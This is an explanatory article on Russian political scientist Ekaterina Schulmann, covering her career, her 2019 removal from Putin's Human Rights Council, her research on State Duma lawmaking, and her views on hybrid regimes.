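# Ekaterina Schulmann: career, research and exile

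## What was Ekaterina Schulmann's career in Russia?

Ekaterina Schulmann (Екатерина Шульман, also spelled Shulman) is a Russian political scientist who studies how officials and legislators make decisions under authoritarian rule. She specializes in lawmaking in the State Duma, the elected lower house of Russia's parliament. Her YouTube channel has more than a million subscribers, according to *Ekaterina Schulmann*, a biography published by the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank where she is a nonresident scholar. She has lived in Germany since April 2022. Before that, she worked in a city administration, in parliament, at a consultancy and at two Moscow universities, and for ten months she sat on a council that advises President Vladimir Putin on human rights.

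### From Tula to the State Duma

Schulmann was born in 1978 in Tula, a city south of Moscow. She finished school there with honours in 1995 and went to Canada, where she graduated in 1996 from George Brown College, a public college in Toronto. She then worked in the general policy office of the Tula city administration from 1996 to 1999, according to the profile *Ekaterina Shulman* on the lecture website Open University, which gives the fullest dates for these years. In 1999 she moved to Moscow, spent about six months as an editor at RIA Novosti, the state news agency, and then took a job at the Duma.

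In the Duma, she worked as an aide to a deputy, then as an analyst for a faction (the group formed by a party's deputies), and also as an expert in the analytical department, which is part of the chamber's central staff. Carnegie's biography names neither the deputy nor the party. From 2001 to 2005 she studied law at what is now the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA), a state university that trains officials.

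Accounts differ on how long Schulmann worked at the Duma. According to her Open University profile, she worked there from 1999 to 2006 and was director for legislative affairs at PBN, a consulting company, from 2007 to 2011. Russia Political Insight's *Catherine Schulmann* gives the same dates in almost the same words, so the two pages probably draw on a single CV and should not count as independent confirmation. Other accounts have her joining PBN in 2006 and staying at the Duma until 2011, which would mean she held both jobs for about five years. The simplest reading is that she left the Duma in 2006, joined PBN around the turn of the year and left PBN in 2011, but no published document settles the question.

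### RANEPA and Shaninka

Schulmann finished postgraduate study in political science at RANEPA in 2011. In 2013 the academy awarded her the degree of Candidate of Sciences, a Russian research degree that English-language biographies usually call a PhD, for a dissertation on how the legislative process had changed. She stayed on to teach, starting in 2013 according to most accounts, or 2014 according to the Open University profile. Biographies call her either a "senior lecturer" or an "associate professor", which are two translations of the same Russian rank, and Russia Political Insight uses both. In 2019 she became head of RANEPA's Center for Legislative Studies. By then she also had a weekly radio programme and the YouTube channel.

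Her other university, the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences, is a private institution known as Shaninka after Teodor Shanin, the British sociologist who founded it in 1995. According to Shaninka's *On Sergey Zuev and his key projects* (2021), the school had just over 1,000 students in late 2021. George Soros's Open Society Institute provided its early funding, and British universities validated its programmes. In June 2018 the state education regulator, Rosobrnadzor, revoked Shaninka's accreditation and its right to award Russian degrees. The school continued to award British degrees until the regulator restored its accreditation in 2020.

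Biographical accounts disagree on whether Schulmann became an associate professor at Shaninka in 2019 or 2021. The date matters because the school could not issue Russian diplomas when she would have joined in 2019. Wilson Center's undated *Ekaterina Schulmann* lists her Shaninka and RANEPA posts side by side, which shows that they overlapped. The RANEPA post appears to have ended first, since Robert Bosch Academy's *Ekaterina Schulmann* (2022), last updated that July, describes it in the past tense and the Shaninka post in the present.

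### The Human Rights Council

In December 2018 Schulmann joined the presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights, usually called the Human Rights Council. Kremlin.ru's *Meeting of the Council for Civil Society and Human Rights* (2018) defines it as a "consultative body" that assists the president in protecting rights and freedoms. The president chooses its members by decree. The meeting of 11 December 2018 was the first after what Putin called a planned rotation, and more than a third of the members were new. Press reports from 2019 gave totals ranging from 50 to 62 members.

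As a consultative body, the Council can advise and make requests, but it cannot free a prisoner, overrule a court or discipline a police officer. In 2018 the television presenter Vladimir Pozner quit, calling it "decorative" and complaining that it had not made one significant decision.

Membership did have its uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Might Before Rights* (2019), members could raise individual cases with Putin in person, and officials and the security services treated them more carefully because of this access. The Council could also write to the heads of agencies, though the agencies did not have to act. Interfax's *Russia's HRC asks heads of several agencies to look into law enforcement's actions* describes a typical case from August 2019. After police broke up a Moscow rally, the Council resolved to write to the interior minister, the head of the National Guard, the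 chief of the Investigative Committee (Russia's main criminal investigation agency) and the prosecutor general. The letters were to ask about excessive force, the detention of journalists who had shown their press cards, and whether police stations had let in lawyers, food and water.

### The 2019 Moscow cases

That rally was part of the largest episode of Schulmann's time on the Council. Protests began in Moscow in mid-July 2019 because officials had kept independent candidates off the ballot for the city legislature election of 8 September. OVD-Info, a group that tracks arrests and finds lawyers for protesters, counted 2,900 people detained at three unauthorised rallies in the capital that summer, two of them over the election (Gershkovich, 2019, *Summer of Discontent*). Speaking as a Council member, Schulmann called OVD-Info's staff "the heroes of our time" and described a growing network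 of organisations and ordinary citizens forming around the detainees.

Most of the people detained faced fines or a few days in a cell, but some faced prison. After a rally on 27 July, the Investigative Committee opened a case under Article 212 of the Criminal Code, which covers mass riots. Human Rights Watch's *Arrests, Criminal Prosecutions for Peaceful Protests* (2019) reports that the authorities arrested 24 people between July and November for rioting, assaulting police or both. One of the accused had thrown two empty plastic bottles towards officers. Human Rights Watch reviewed video footage and called the riot charges groundless.

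Schulmann met detainees at police stations, wrote her own analysis of events, criticised the authorities in interviews and helped with the defence in court. In OVD-Info's *«Правозащитное поле зачищают»* (2019), an article on the pressure on Russian rights groups that October, she says the members who worked on the cases had concluded that there were no mass riots, so Article 212 did not apply. Her argument was useful because, without a riot, the prosecution had to show what each person had done.

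The Council also wrote to the Moscow prosecutor's office asking it to review two sentences. Konstantin Kotov, a software engineer, had received four years for taking part in several unauthorised gatherings within six months, after an investigation that took less than a week. Pavel Ustinov, an actor, had received three and a half years for dislocating an officer's shoulder. Video showed Ustinov standing outside a metro station looking at his phone when officers tackled him.

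On 3 September investigators dropped the riot charges against several of the accused, including the man with the bottles, who had confessed. An appeal court replaced Ustinov's prison term with a one-year suspended sentence on 30 September, and in April 2020 the Moscow City Court cut Kotov's term to less than a year and a half. It is hard to give the Council much of the credit. Human Rights Watch attributes Ustinov's release to a public campaign by actors, pop stars and other celebrities, some of whom had always been loyal to the Kremlin. The Council's letter was one of many objections, and several other defendants went to prison for two years or more.

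### Removal by decree

On 21 October 2019 Putin signed two orders. One dismissed the Council's chair, Mikhail Fedotov, because he had turned 70, and replaced him with Valery Fadeyev, a former state television host and a senior member of the ruling party, United Russia. The other removed Schulmann and three colleagues: Pavel Chikov, head of the Agora human rights group; Ilya Shablinsky, an electoral law specialist; and Yevgeny Bobrov, a lawyer. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints Kremlin-friendly chair and gives independent professionals the boot* (2019), Schulmann had served for less than a year, and she alerted the press to the change of chair by posting a copy of the order on Facebook. The decree is public, and the Carnegie and Robert Bosch Academy biographies both end her membership in October 2019, so accounts that keep her on the Council until 2022 are wrong.

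Two more members left voluntarily. Tamara Morshchakova, a retired judge of the Constitutional Court, resigned over Fadeyev's appointment. The historian Svetlana Aivazova asked to leave, citing the reshuffle and her health.

AFP's *Putin removes critical voices from his rights council* (2019) quotes Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov calling the change "a rotation". Some evidence supports this explanation. Putin had replaced more than a third of the Council only the year before, and federal officials did face an age limit. Some outspoken critics also kept their seats, including the anti-torture campaigner Igor Kalyapin, who had attended the Council's August meeting on the protests.

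Most people outside the Kremlin read it as a reprisal. Tatyana Lokshina of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Interfax's *Reshuffles affect Russia's HRC strongly*, called it "a punishment for excessive activity". Shablinsky pointed to his commission's finding that officials had unlawfully refused to register 29 candidates. The election monitor Grigory Melkonyants told the newspaper Kommersant that a presidential adviser's term can be extended past the age limit. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that 30 of the Council's members had asked Putin to extend Fedotov's.

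Reprisal fits the facts better than routine rotation. All four members removed had worked on the protest cases, and they were preparing reports on the election and its aftermath when the decree came. A routine rotation does not usually remove someone who joined in the previous one. Fadeyev said that he had not been particularly interested in the summer's protests and wanted to give more attention to "social rights" such as decent wages and health care. Reprisal is still an inference from who was removed and when, since the decree gave no reason. Kalyapin kept his seat, which suggests that working on the protests was not enough by itself to get a member removed.

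Schulmann did not sound sorry to lose her seat on the Council. "Everyone is free!" she wrote in a Facebook post quoted in The Moscow Times' *Putin Appoints TV Presenter as Human Rights Head, Pushes Out Liberals* (2019). She added that there would now be no need for "demonstrative exits". Her removal spared her from having to either resign in protest or answer for whatever the new chair said. On her YouTube channel, she said the Council had never had any powers and predicted that its remaining independent members would drift away.

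Meduza's *Putin expels human rights activists from Council for Human Rights* (2022) reports that Putin removed ten more people from the Council in November 2022, including Kalyapin. By December 2025 the Council had about 60 members, whose views The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025) describes as increasingly pro-Kremlin.

### The Zuev case

Schulmann went back to teaching and broadcasting, and in April 2021 the Federal Chamber of Advocates, the national bar association, gave her a medal for contributing to the rule of law. Six months later police arrested Sergey Zuev, her rector at Shaninka. He had run Shaninka since 2011, according to the school. He had also built up RANEPA's Institute for Social Sciences, so his arrest alarmed people at both universities where she had made her academic career.

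On the evening of 11 October 2021 officers took Zuev, then 67, from a hospital where doctors were treating him for high blood pressure. The Bell's *Outcry as head of top university arrested in fraud case* reports that he was accused of helping to embezzle 21 million roubles, about $300,000, from an Education Ministry foundation. Investigators said that Marina Rakova, a former deputy education minister, had commissioned work from Shaninka and that falsified reports covered up the theft of the payment. Zuev denied the accusation, and the school said it had delivered everything in its contracts.

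RFE/RL's *Arrest Of Russian University Rector Sparks Fears Of Further Clampdown* reports that several of Zuev's supporters saw his arrest as an attack on a liberal university that the state had already tried to close once. The Bell's reporting suggests a more mundane explanation, that Shaninka was caught in somebody else's feud. The case against Rakova reportedly began with a review by the Russian Academy of Education, whose head, Olga Vasilyeva, was Rakova's former boss and by several accounts her enemy. Both explanations could be true, since a school with few allies in government is an easy target when investigators need a contractor to charge.

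Schulmann spoke publicly in Zuev's defence, signed a collective letter for him and waited outside the courthouse during hearings with his other friends and colleagues. About 650 academics, including Nobel laureates, asked the authorities to let him await trial at home. A court had put him under house arrest, but prosecutors appealed, and on 9 November he went to a pre-trial prison, weeks after heart surgery.

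Zuev's case suggests how little influence the Council that Schulmann had left could have. Paramonova (2022) recounts in *To teach a lesson to a scientist* that Putin said at his meeting with the Human Rights Council at the end of 2021 that he saw no need to keep Zuev behind bars. Members could hope to do no more than raise a case with Putin, and although he gave the answer everyone wanted, Zuev was still in custody the following June.

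In early April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Interior Ministry asked Shaninka for the employment contracts, payroll records and time sheets of ten lecturers, including Schulmann, who had criticised the authorities. On 12 April she announced that she had left for a fellowship in Germany.

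## What did Schulmann find out about how Russian laws are made?

Schulmann's research is about the State Duma, the chamber where she worked in her twenties. Journalists and scholars have long called it a rubber stamp, meaning that it passes whatever the executive sends it without changes. Schulmann accepts the label for the period from about 2003 to 2011. After that, she argues, officials and interest groups fought inside the Duma over the contents of laws, and bills changed as a result. In her account, deputies often act for an agency or a business group rather than for voters.

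### The dissertation and the first book

Schulmann wrote her 2013 RANEPA dissertation, *Политические условия и факторы трансформации законотворческого процесса в современной России* ("Political Conditions and Factors of Transformation in the Legislative Process in Modern Russia"), under Elena Morozova's supervision. A year later she published the book *Законотворчество как политический процесс* ("Lawmaking as a Political Process").

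Both titles use the Russian word for "lawmaking" where a lawyer would normally write "legislative". *Предметное поле законодательных исследований в политической науке* (Pomiguev, 2023), a review of research on parliaments, cites Schulmann's 2014 work for a detailed account of the difference. The legislative process is the fixed series of stages through which a parliament adopts an act. Lawmaking also includes what happens earlier, starting when somebody sees a need for a law. Pomiguev thinks political scientists largely invented the distinction to distance themselves from lawyers. He may be right, but the wider word suits Schulmann's subject because much of the bargaining she describes happens before a bill reaches the Duma.

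### Why agencies go through deputies

Schulmann set out her argument for English-speaking readers in *Duma-2014 Report* (2015), an article for the journal Russian Politics & Law. She begins with the Duma's history. The first two convocations, in the 1990s, were chaotic and fought the executive. The third had a brief period of professionalism and real competition, and the fourth and fifth were rubber stamps. The sixth, which began in 2011, brought back the chaos, but now only the ruling bureaucracy, broadly defined, took part in it.

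In the rubber-stamp years, only bills from the president, the government, leading members of United Russia and the chairs of Duma committees had a chance of passing. By an unspoken rule, the Duma adopted government bills unchanged. The Moscow Times' *Duma Ends in Rubber-Stamp Ruling Frenzy* (2011) describes the last session of the fifth Convocation, at which Putin, then prime minister, thanked the deputies for their work. The Duma had approved the vast majority of the bills it received, and Putin called this a great advantage over other countries in a time of crisis.

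By 2014 the unspoken rule no longer held. A package of advertising amendments from one deputy, Igor Zotov, passed in eleven days, and a bill from a group of deputies limiting foreign ownership of Russian media passed in nine. Meanwhile, government bills, including an ambitious one on industrial development, stalled or came out heavily rewritten.

Schulmann's explanation rests on the rules about who may introduce a bill. The president, the government, individual deputies, individual senators (members of the upper house, the Federation Council), the Federation Council as a body, regional legislatures and the Supreme Court all have this right. A single ministry does not, so it has to get its proposal through a government commission on legislative work, where other ministries can block it. The security agencies, the Prosecutor General's Office and the Investigative Committee have no right to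 introduce bills at all. If an agency cannot introduce a bill, or expects its rivals to block its bill in the commission, it can look for a deputy willing to sponsor it.

This is why Schulmann calls the Duma "a kind of administrative stock exchange" for the political elites. Officials and well-connected groups take their proposals there and compete to turn them into law. She also calls it a parody of a real parliament, because these groups have taken the place of the electorate.

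Schulmann refuses to call any of this lobbying. Lobbying, she says, requires business groups outside the state that push their agendas through it, whereas in Russia the "outside interests" are the deputies themselves. This distinction is hard to maintain because the same article describes how groups outside the circle of decision makers bring their bills to deputies, which most people would call lobbying. Duma Bingo, a project that tracks lobbying in the Russian parliament, uses a broader definition that clearly covers Schulmann's stock exchange. Its February 2025 report for Russia.Post defines lobbying as promoting the political interests of individuals or organised groups.

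### The laws of 2014

The numbers in *Duma-2014 Report* come from the Duma's annual report on the state of Russian legislation. According to the article, 555 bills became law in 2014.

| Who introduced the bill | Laws in 2014 | Share of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 256 | 46% |
| Duma deputies | 188 | 34% |
| President | 45 | 8% |
| Regional legislatures | 34 | 6% |
| Individual senators | 29 | 5% |
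| Supreme Court | 3 | 0.5% |
| Federation Council as a body | 1 | 0.2% |

The government and the president together introduced 54% of the year's laws, and deputies introduced about a third. The rows add up to 556, one more than the stated total, but this error in the count is too small to change these shares noticeably.

Schulmann puts more weight on the spring. By the end of the spring session, Putin had signed 155 laws introduced by deputies and only 120 introduced by the government, which she calls unprecedented. She explains that the government overtook the deputies in the autumn because it introduces the federal budget and accompanying bills then, and in 2014 it added anti-crisis measures. That doesn't explain why the number of deputies' laws dropped. If both counts start in January, deputies had 155 laws by the summer and added just 33 in the rest of the year, so the spring surge may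 have been limited to one session.

She also notes that bills from the president and the government were spending longer in the Duma than before, which she interprets as longer discussion. The extra time is weaker evidence than the rewriting, because a bill can sit in a committee for months without anybody discussing it. Open vetoes were rare. Since the sixth Convocation began, Putin had vetoed one bill, on the Skolkovo innovation centre, in late 2012. The Federation Council had vetoed 18, and Putin signed 14 of those after minor changes.

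### The fees on small businesses

Schulmann's best example is a set of fees on small businesses that moved from one bill to another in the autumn of 2014. A Russian bill has three readings in the Duma. The second is for amendments, and the responsible committee can change the text at that stage. Deputies have long used this stage to slip in unrelated provisions quickly and quietly.

The fees first appeared among the changes to a government bill on tax policy. This time people noticed, and after an uproar the Duma passed the tax bill without them. The fees then turned up in a different bill, by the deputy Andrei Makarov, which had passed its first reading on 14 October. The original fees covered every municipality in Russia, but by the bill's second reading, on 18 November, they applied only to Moscow, St Petersburg and Sevastopol, the main city of Crimea, which Russia had annexed that March.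 The rates were also lower, and fewer kinds of business had to pay. The Duma gave the bill its third reading on 25 November.

The day before that vote, Schulmann published a newspaper column, *Russian Parliament Is Slipping Back to 90s Chaos* (2014). She wrote that nobody could influence the system directly, but that it was "scared of any outside noise" and reacted to it unpredictably. The longer article explains that this is because politicians want to know which of their decisions might cause unrest but have no reliable way of finding out. They therefore pay close attention to opinion polls and to petitions on the website Change.org, which for some reason worked better than the state's own petition site. They also correct laws late. Sometimes they announce a law and put it on hold, as they did with a bill to compensate companies for losses in foreign courts. Other times they pass one and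 start amending it at once, as with the rules for international payment systems.

The fees are good evidence for this part of the argument but weaker evidence for the stock exchange, because Schulmann does not say which ministry, city or business group wanted them.

### Noble's evidence and the joint chapter

Most of the systematic evidence comes from Ben Noble, a political scientist who wrote an Oxford doctorate on the Duma, *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (2015). Some bills from the executive did not pass quickly and unamended, as they would have if the Duma were a rubber stamp. Others who had noticed this usually credited deputies, but Noble argues that the executive itself was responsible. Its factions use the parliament to watch, challenge and amend each other's proposals, which can happen even if every deputy is completely obedient.

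Noble summarised the research for general readers in The Conversation. He collected bills that the president and the government submitted between 2008 and 2013 and that became law. After removing types that were hard to compare, he measured how much the text of each of the remaining 837 changed between submission and signature. Bills were usually amended. One bill submitted in June 2013 had two pages on aircraft registration, while the final version in October had 65 pages, much of it about taxes.

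To find out who was behind the changes, Noble ran a statistical analysis and studied individual bills in detail. Both methods pointed to disputes within the executive. Sometimes ministers in a hurry sent a bill to the Duma before they had finished negotiating. In other cases, an official whom colleagues had left out of the cabinet discussion learned of a bill only when it reached the Duma, and fought it there.

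The 837 bills all became law, so they cannot show how often the Duma stops one. The doctorate deals with failure separately and lists 39 cases. The amount of new text is also only a rough guide to scrutiny. The bill on aircraft registration grew by 63 pages because someone used it to carry tax amendments, much as happened with the small-business fees.

Noble and Schulmann did not reach their conclusions independently. Noble met her near the end of his 2011–2013 fieldwork in Moscow, and his acknowledgements call her a "crucial sounding board" who told him stories and retrieved information from the Duma library. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, although Noble's comparison of the texts is evidence in its own right.

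In *Not Just a Rubber Stamp* (2018), a chapter in a book on how Putin's Russia makes decisions, Noble and Schulmann found that the Duma was mainly a place where rival bureaucrats, and occasionally businesses, fought over policy. The book's editor, Treisman, writes in *Rethinking Putin's Political Order* (2017) that the result usually reflected the players' relative skill, luck and persistence rather than a compromise. He contrasts Noble and Schulmann's view with two academic theories about parliaments in autocracies. One holds that a ruler uses parliament to buy off potential opponents with seats and favours, and the other that parliament helps enforce deals between the ruler and other powerful people.

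The chapter also tried to link particular deputies to the interests they served, but this part is less reliable. Noble later wrote in *Volodin's Duma* that it drew on "the swirl of whispers" from insiders and observers, and he recommended an investigation by Transparency International's Russian branch as more comprehensive.

### Whose bill is it?

If agencies hide their role by having deputies introduce their bills, the official list of sponsors does not show who wrote them. This is a problem for Schulmann's own figures. Ministries, security agencies or companies may have written some of the 188 laws that deputies introduced in 2014. A rise in deputies' bills could mean that deputies had become more active, or only that the executive was using them more to introduce its own bills.

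Later cases show how common the practice was. Noble reports that in 2019 the Finance Ministry had a deputy and a senator introduce one of its bills to avoid first needing other ministries' consent. The University of Oxford's *Presidential Proxies* discusses a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that the Presidential Administration, Putin's executive office, was increasingly getting senators to introduce its bills, although the constitution allows the president to introduce them directly.

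Criticism from deputies can mislead in the same way. In November 2019 Vedomosti reported that deputies had unexpectedly attacked a government bill that would make Promsvyazbank the main bank for the arms industry. According to Noble, the real dispute pitted the Finance Ministry, which had drafted the bill on Putin's orders, against the Defence Ministry and the state corporation Rostec.

None of this amounts to parliamentary independence, and both scholars mostly avoid claiming that it does. Noble warns that deputies can remain "impotent loyalists" who approve whatever the ministries settle on. Schulmann wrote in *Duma-2014 Report* that the chaos of the sixth Convocation might count as "a sort of democratization process", but she immediately added that only the bureaucracy had a voice in it. Her suggestion that it was a sort of democratization now looks too generous.

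The Duma can still be described as a rubber stamp when the executive is united. In 2019 a bill on organised crime that Putin had introduced passed its first reading on 21 February and its third on 14 March with no votes against. The Kennan Institute's *New Rules, New Members, Same Results?*, written after the 2016 election, says that the Duma was widely seen as a rubber stamp but had also come to resemble an expensive forum for wealthy elites to promote their interests. Either description can fit, depending on the bill.

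### The forecasts for 2015 and 2016

Schulmann ended *Duma-2014 Report* with three predictions, and they have a mixed record.

She expected a growing rift between the Duma and the government, above all over the budget. A reform in 2004–2006 had severely restricted the Duma's power to change the budget, and she thought the speaker, Sergey Naryshkin, might use the economic crisis to win some of it back. The open quarrels that Noble describes came after Vyacheslav Volodin, who had managed the Duma from the Presidential Administration, became speaker in October 2016. Volodin questioned the economic development minister harshly in public and called the government's delays in reporting on deputies' bills "similar to a crime". But he did not lead the Duma to reject government bills often, and Noble dismisses his public criticism as political theatre.

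Her second prediction was that "confiscatory" laws, meant to raise money for the budget, would gain ground on "repressive" ones about rallies, the press and civic groups. She said this would be a change of focus, not a political thaw, but it has still proved the least accurate of her predictions. Personal bankruptcy, one of the economic measures on her list, did take effect in October 2015. But in May of that year Russia had adopted a law that lets prosecutors ban foreign organisations as "undesirable", and in July 2016 it adopted the Yarovaya package, which requires phone and internet companies to store their users' messages.

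Finally, she thought deputies would introduce more and more bills for publicity as the 2016 election approached, and that knowing who had introduced a bill would be even less help in predicting whether it would pass. Commentators had credited Volodin, then still in the Kremlin, with allowing deputies this freedom. Schulmann thought they were mistaking an objective political process for one bureaucrat's decision, and wrote that no Kremlin official could stop it. She may have been right about the campaign. After the election, however, Volodin began filtering bills before deputies could introduce them and cracked down on absence from sessions. Noble concluded that the Duma's new weight depended heavily on Volodin personally, which suggests that Schulmann had underestimated what one well-placed official could do.

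### Wartime laws

Schulmann kept studying parliament's legislation in later work, including a policy memo, *The Russian Parliament and the Pandemic* (2021), whose subtitle lists "retaliatory laws" among its subjects. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Duma passed much harsher laws that punished people for spreading unofficial information about the war, widened the definition of treason and tightened the restrictions on "foreign agents", a legal status for people and groups said to be under foreign influence.

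In a 2022 interview for the Robert Bosch Academy's *Introduced*, Schulmann pointed out that members of parliament, rather than the government or the president, had introduced most of these bills. She said this was meant to present the restrictions as the common will of a united society, expressed through the "people's representatives". The government itself introduced the economic measures, such as support for strategic industries under sanctions.

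That is a different use of deputies from the one she described in 2014, in which an agency introduced a bill under a deputy's name to get around its rivals. If the Kremlin wanted the laws to look popular, that would explain the choice of deputies better than the more mundane reason her earlier article suggests, that the security agencies cannot introduce bills. Putin could have introduced any of these bills himself, and the organised crime bill shows how easily the Duma would have passed them.

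Later events fit her reading. According to Duma Bingo's report for Russia.Post, deputies have increasingly adopted laws with hundreds of sponsors since the invasion, to display unity and loyalty to the Kremlin. Such bills are informally called "mass graves", and some pass so quickly that not every deputy has time to read them. Mass sponsorship also makes research harder, because a shared signature is weak evidence of an alliance when hundreds of other deputies have signed too. Zaripov (2025), for example, uses lawmaking activity and co-sponsor networks to study the chairs of Duma committees from the sixth Convocation to the eighth.

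### How the Duma compares with other parliaments under dictatorship

Recent research on other countries supports the idea that conflict inside a regime can give its parliament a role in lawmaking. In *Legislating with the autocrat?*, Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) introduce their book on lawmaking in three dictatorships with two examples. In 1979 Argentina's military government proposed a new system for sharing revenue with the provinces. The provincial governors, who were also officers, took their objections to the commission of officers that reviewed legislation, and the commission struck out a crucial part of the bill. In Spain in 1957, members of the Cortes, Franco's parliament, proposed 44 amendments to a bill on taxes and spending. Franco rejected most of them, and the law passed essentially as the government had written it.

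They attribute this to the strength of the factions. When factions are united and well rooted in the regime, they can resist their partners, and the parliament gains influence. The publisher's summary of the book, *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* (2026), calls the two outcomes "reviser" and "notary" legislatures. A reviser, like Argentina's, amends and rejects a significant share of the executive's bills and can block policies the dictator wants. A notary, like Spain's, may amend bills but rarely rejects them. Brazil's legislature moved between the two under military rule.

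The Duma that Schulmann and Noble describe looks much more like a notary, though Russia is not one of the three cases. The executive's bills change a great deal there but seldom fail, and the ministries that fight over them all answer to a president who can replace their ministers.

Pertsev reports in *Volodin Against the Political Bloc* that Volodin delayed a bill that would have allowed elections without paper ballots. The bill came from the part of the Presidential Administration that handles domestic politics. While it sat with the Duma's staff, the Communist Party campaigned against it, the head of the Central Election Commission had to defend it in public, and Volodin announced an amendment to keep the paper ballots.

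## How does Schulmann explain politics to the public, and what do critics say?

Schulmann is best known for her newspaper columns, radio appearances and YouTube videos, in which she explains Russian politics using concepts from academic political science. One of these concepts, the hybrid regime, attracted much attention before the war. A hybrid regime has formally democratic institutions, but its rulers limit real competition. Schulmann thought Russia was one and that such regimes rarely become full dictatorships. That forecast has held up poorly since 2022, and several critics had disputed it years earlier.

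### Columns, radio and YouTube

From 2013, Schulmann wrote for the business newspaper Vedomosti, the magazine The New Times and several websites. In 2015 she published a collection of columns, *Практическая политология: пособие по контакту с реальностью*, which the Carnegie Endowment translates as "Practical Political Science: A Guide to Contact with Reality". Some lists of her books also include *Возвращение государства* ("Return of the State", 2023), but Carnegie's does not, so the attribution is doubtful.

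In 2017 she began presenting *Status* (Статус), a weekly programme on the radio station Echo of Moscow. It aired on Tuesdays at 9 p.m. and combined current political and legal topics with some teaching. Carnegie describes the station as independent, although it belonged to Gazprom Media, part of the state-owned energy company Gazprom. On 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the censorship agency Roskomnadzor took Echo off the air.

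*Status* continued online through a collaboration between Zhivoy Gvozd, a successor to Echo of Moscow, and the Russian service of the German media group Bild. Schulmann's co-presenter, Maksim Kurnikov, had worked at Echo of Moscow. By February 2024 he was a leading editor at Bild's Russian service and ran an online outlet called Echo, according to Klimenko's *Exclusive Interview with Maksim Kurnikov* (2024). In August 2026, *Status* also had a page on Echo's website.

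Schulmann also linked the programme to her designation as a foreign agent. She said the Justice Ministry considered her politically active because she was a political scientist with a politics show on YouTube, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann declared foreign agent* (2022). When Kurnikov objected that Echo of Moscow had received no foreign money, she replied that the ministry thought otherwise.

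Schulmann opened her YouTube channel in 2016. It had a million subscribers by August 2022, and 1.22 million subscribers and 227 million views in a 2026 count. The channel had therefore reached more than four-fifths of its present subscriber total about four months after she left Russia. The totals don't measure how many subscribers live in Russia or still watch. A viewer in Moscow can appear to be in Amsterdam by using a VPN, which hides a user's location, and one person can account for hundreds of views.

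The little polling evidence from before Schulmann left Russia suggests that her audience went well beyond the teenagers who shared clips and memes of her. In 2020 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that she was one of the most inspiring Russians for respondents aged 40 to 55. The finding covers only that age group, so it doesn't show how well known or popular she was in the country as a whole.

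### What is a hybrid regime?

At the start of 2017 Schulmann discussed hybrid regimes in a long interview with the news site Rosbalt, which Goble (2017) summarises in English in *Can Putin's 'Hybrid' Russia Transform Itself*. A hybrid regime, she said, is "externally democratic but internally not". By her test, a country with at least two parties and regular elections is not a classic autocracy, however authoritarian its government may be. Schulmann (2016), in *Dictatorship 101*, had already placed most of the world's countries somewhere between democracy and autocracy. These countries, she wrote, have no firing squads for dissenters, keep their borders open and let other parties compete with the ruling one.

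Others had applied the term to Russia before her. In *Overmanaged Democracy in Russia* (2010), Petrov, Lipman and Hale argued that autocracies with some democratic elements can be stable in the short term but not in the long term. They thought Russia's system was unlikely to survive Putin.

Schulmann was more impressed by how well such regimes adapt. She told Rosbalt that a hybrid regime's only aim is survival and that an ideology would hinder it, so Putin could adopt ideas and drop them. In her view, he did not need mass repression either. One show trial is enough to frighten a society if every television channel covers it, and the state does not need to stop unhappy people from leaving.

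Relations with other countries are harder to manage. The regime needs some isolation, which officials call "sovereignty", but neither the elite nor the public wants to give up foreign goods and markets. Schulmann calls this the "hybrid paradox". Such governments make a lot of threats but do much less to cut themselves off. They also form alliances with one another, though she didn't expect the members to be very loyal, since each mainly wants leverage over rich countries.

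Drawing on the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, Schulmann argues that a hybrid regime's foreign ties partly determine whether it becomes more democratic. Trade, treaties and alliances ("linkage") make democratization more likely. Dependence on a powerful partner ("leverage") encourages democracy if the partner is democratic and autocracy if the partner is autocratic, like Russia or China.

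She gets Levitsky and Way's remaining factor, "organizational power", partly wrong. She describes it as a regime's ability to imitate democratic institutions, which she says promotes democracy over time. Levitsky and Way use the term for the strength of the state and the ruling party, which helps autocrats stay in power. Schulmann does say that a unified bureaucracy and a powerful repressive machine favour authoritarianism, but as a separate point.

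Overall she was fairly optimistic, because Russia's population was ageing and protests tend to be peaceful and legal in a country where most people are over forty. She told Rosbalt that most hybrid regimes last 15 years and then begin to reform. By her count, Russia reached that age in 2014 and then began experimenting with ways to keep the system going. But Russia also annexed Crimea in 2014, which makes that year an odd starting point for reform, and the average lifespan of hybrid regimes doesn't help much in predicting what one of them will do.

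Schulmann could name only one hybrid regime that had become a tyranny, Belarus, and in *Dictatorship 101* she wrote that a hybrid was unlikely to turn fascist abruptly. Russia has since become far more repressive, but by her test it would still be a hybrid, because several parties sit in the Duma and four candidates stood in the 2024 presidential election.

Marc Plattner, coeditor of the Journal of Democracy, told the Levada Center sociologist Denis Volkov that he would instead call the Russian system "hegemonic authoritarian" or "hegemonic electoral authoritarian". Either term fits present-day Russia better because it allows for elections that the ruler has no real chance of losing.

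### Democracy by mistake

In *How Regime Self-Preservation Could Accidentally Democratize Russia*, Schulmann (2017) describes two ways a hybrid regime could become democratic even if the people in charge don't want it to.

One of Schulmann's explanations involves what political scientists call dormant institutions, which have powers on paper but don't use them because the real decisions are made in the security services, the presidential administration or informal settings such as the sauna. Her main example is Russia's parliament, which neither appoints ministers nor manages the budget. When a ruler's personal power weakens, such a body can start using its legal powers, as the Fascist Grand Council did when it suddenly turned on Mussolini in 1943.

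In late 2017 Schulmann thought this was starting in Russia. The presidential administration was losing its hold on domestic politics, the Duma was becoming more active, and Igor Sechin, an old friend of Putin's who ran the oil company Rosneft, was suffering from the publicity around a court case. She expected people with official posts to do better from then on than people with informal access. The Duma's new influence is weak evidence for this, because it rested largely on Volodin himself, which is typical of personal power.

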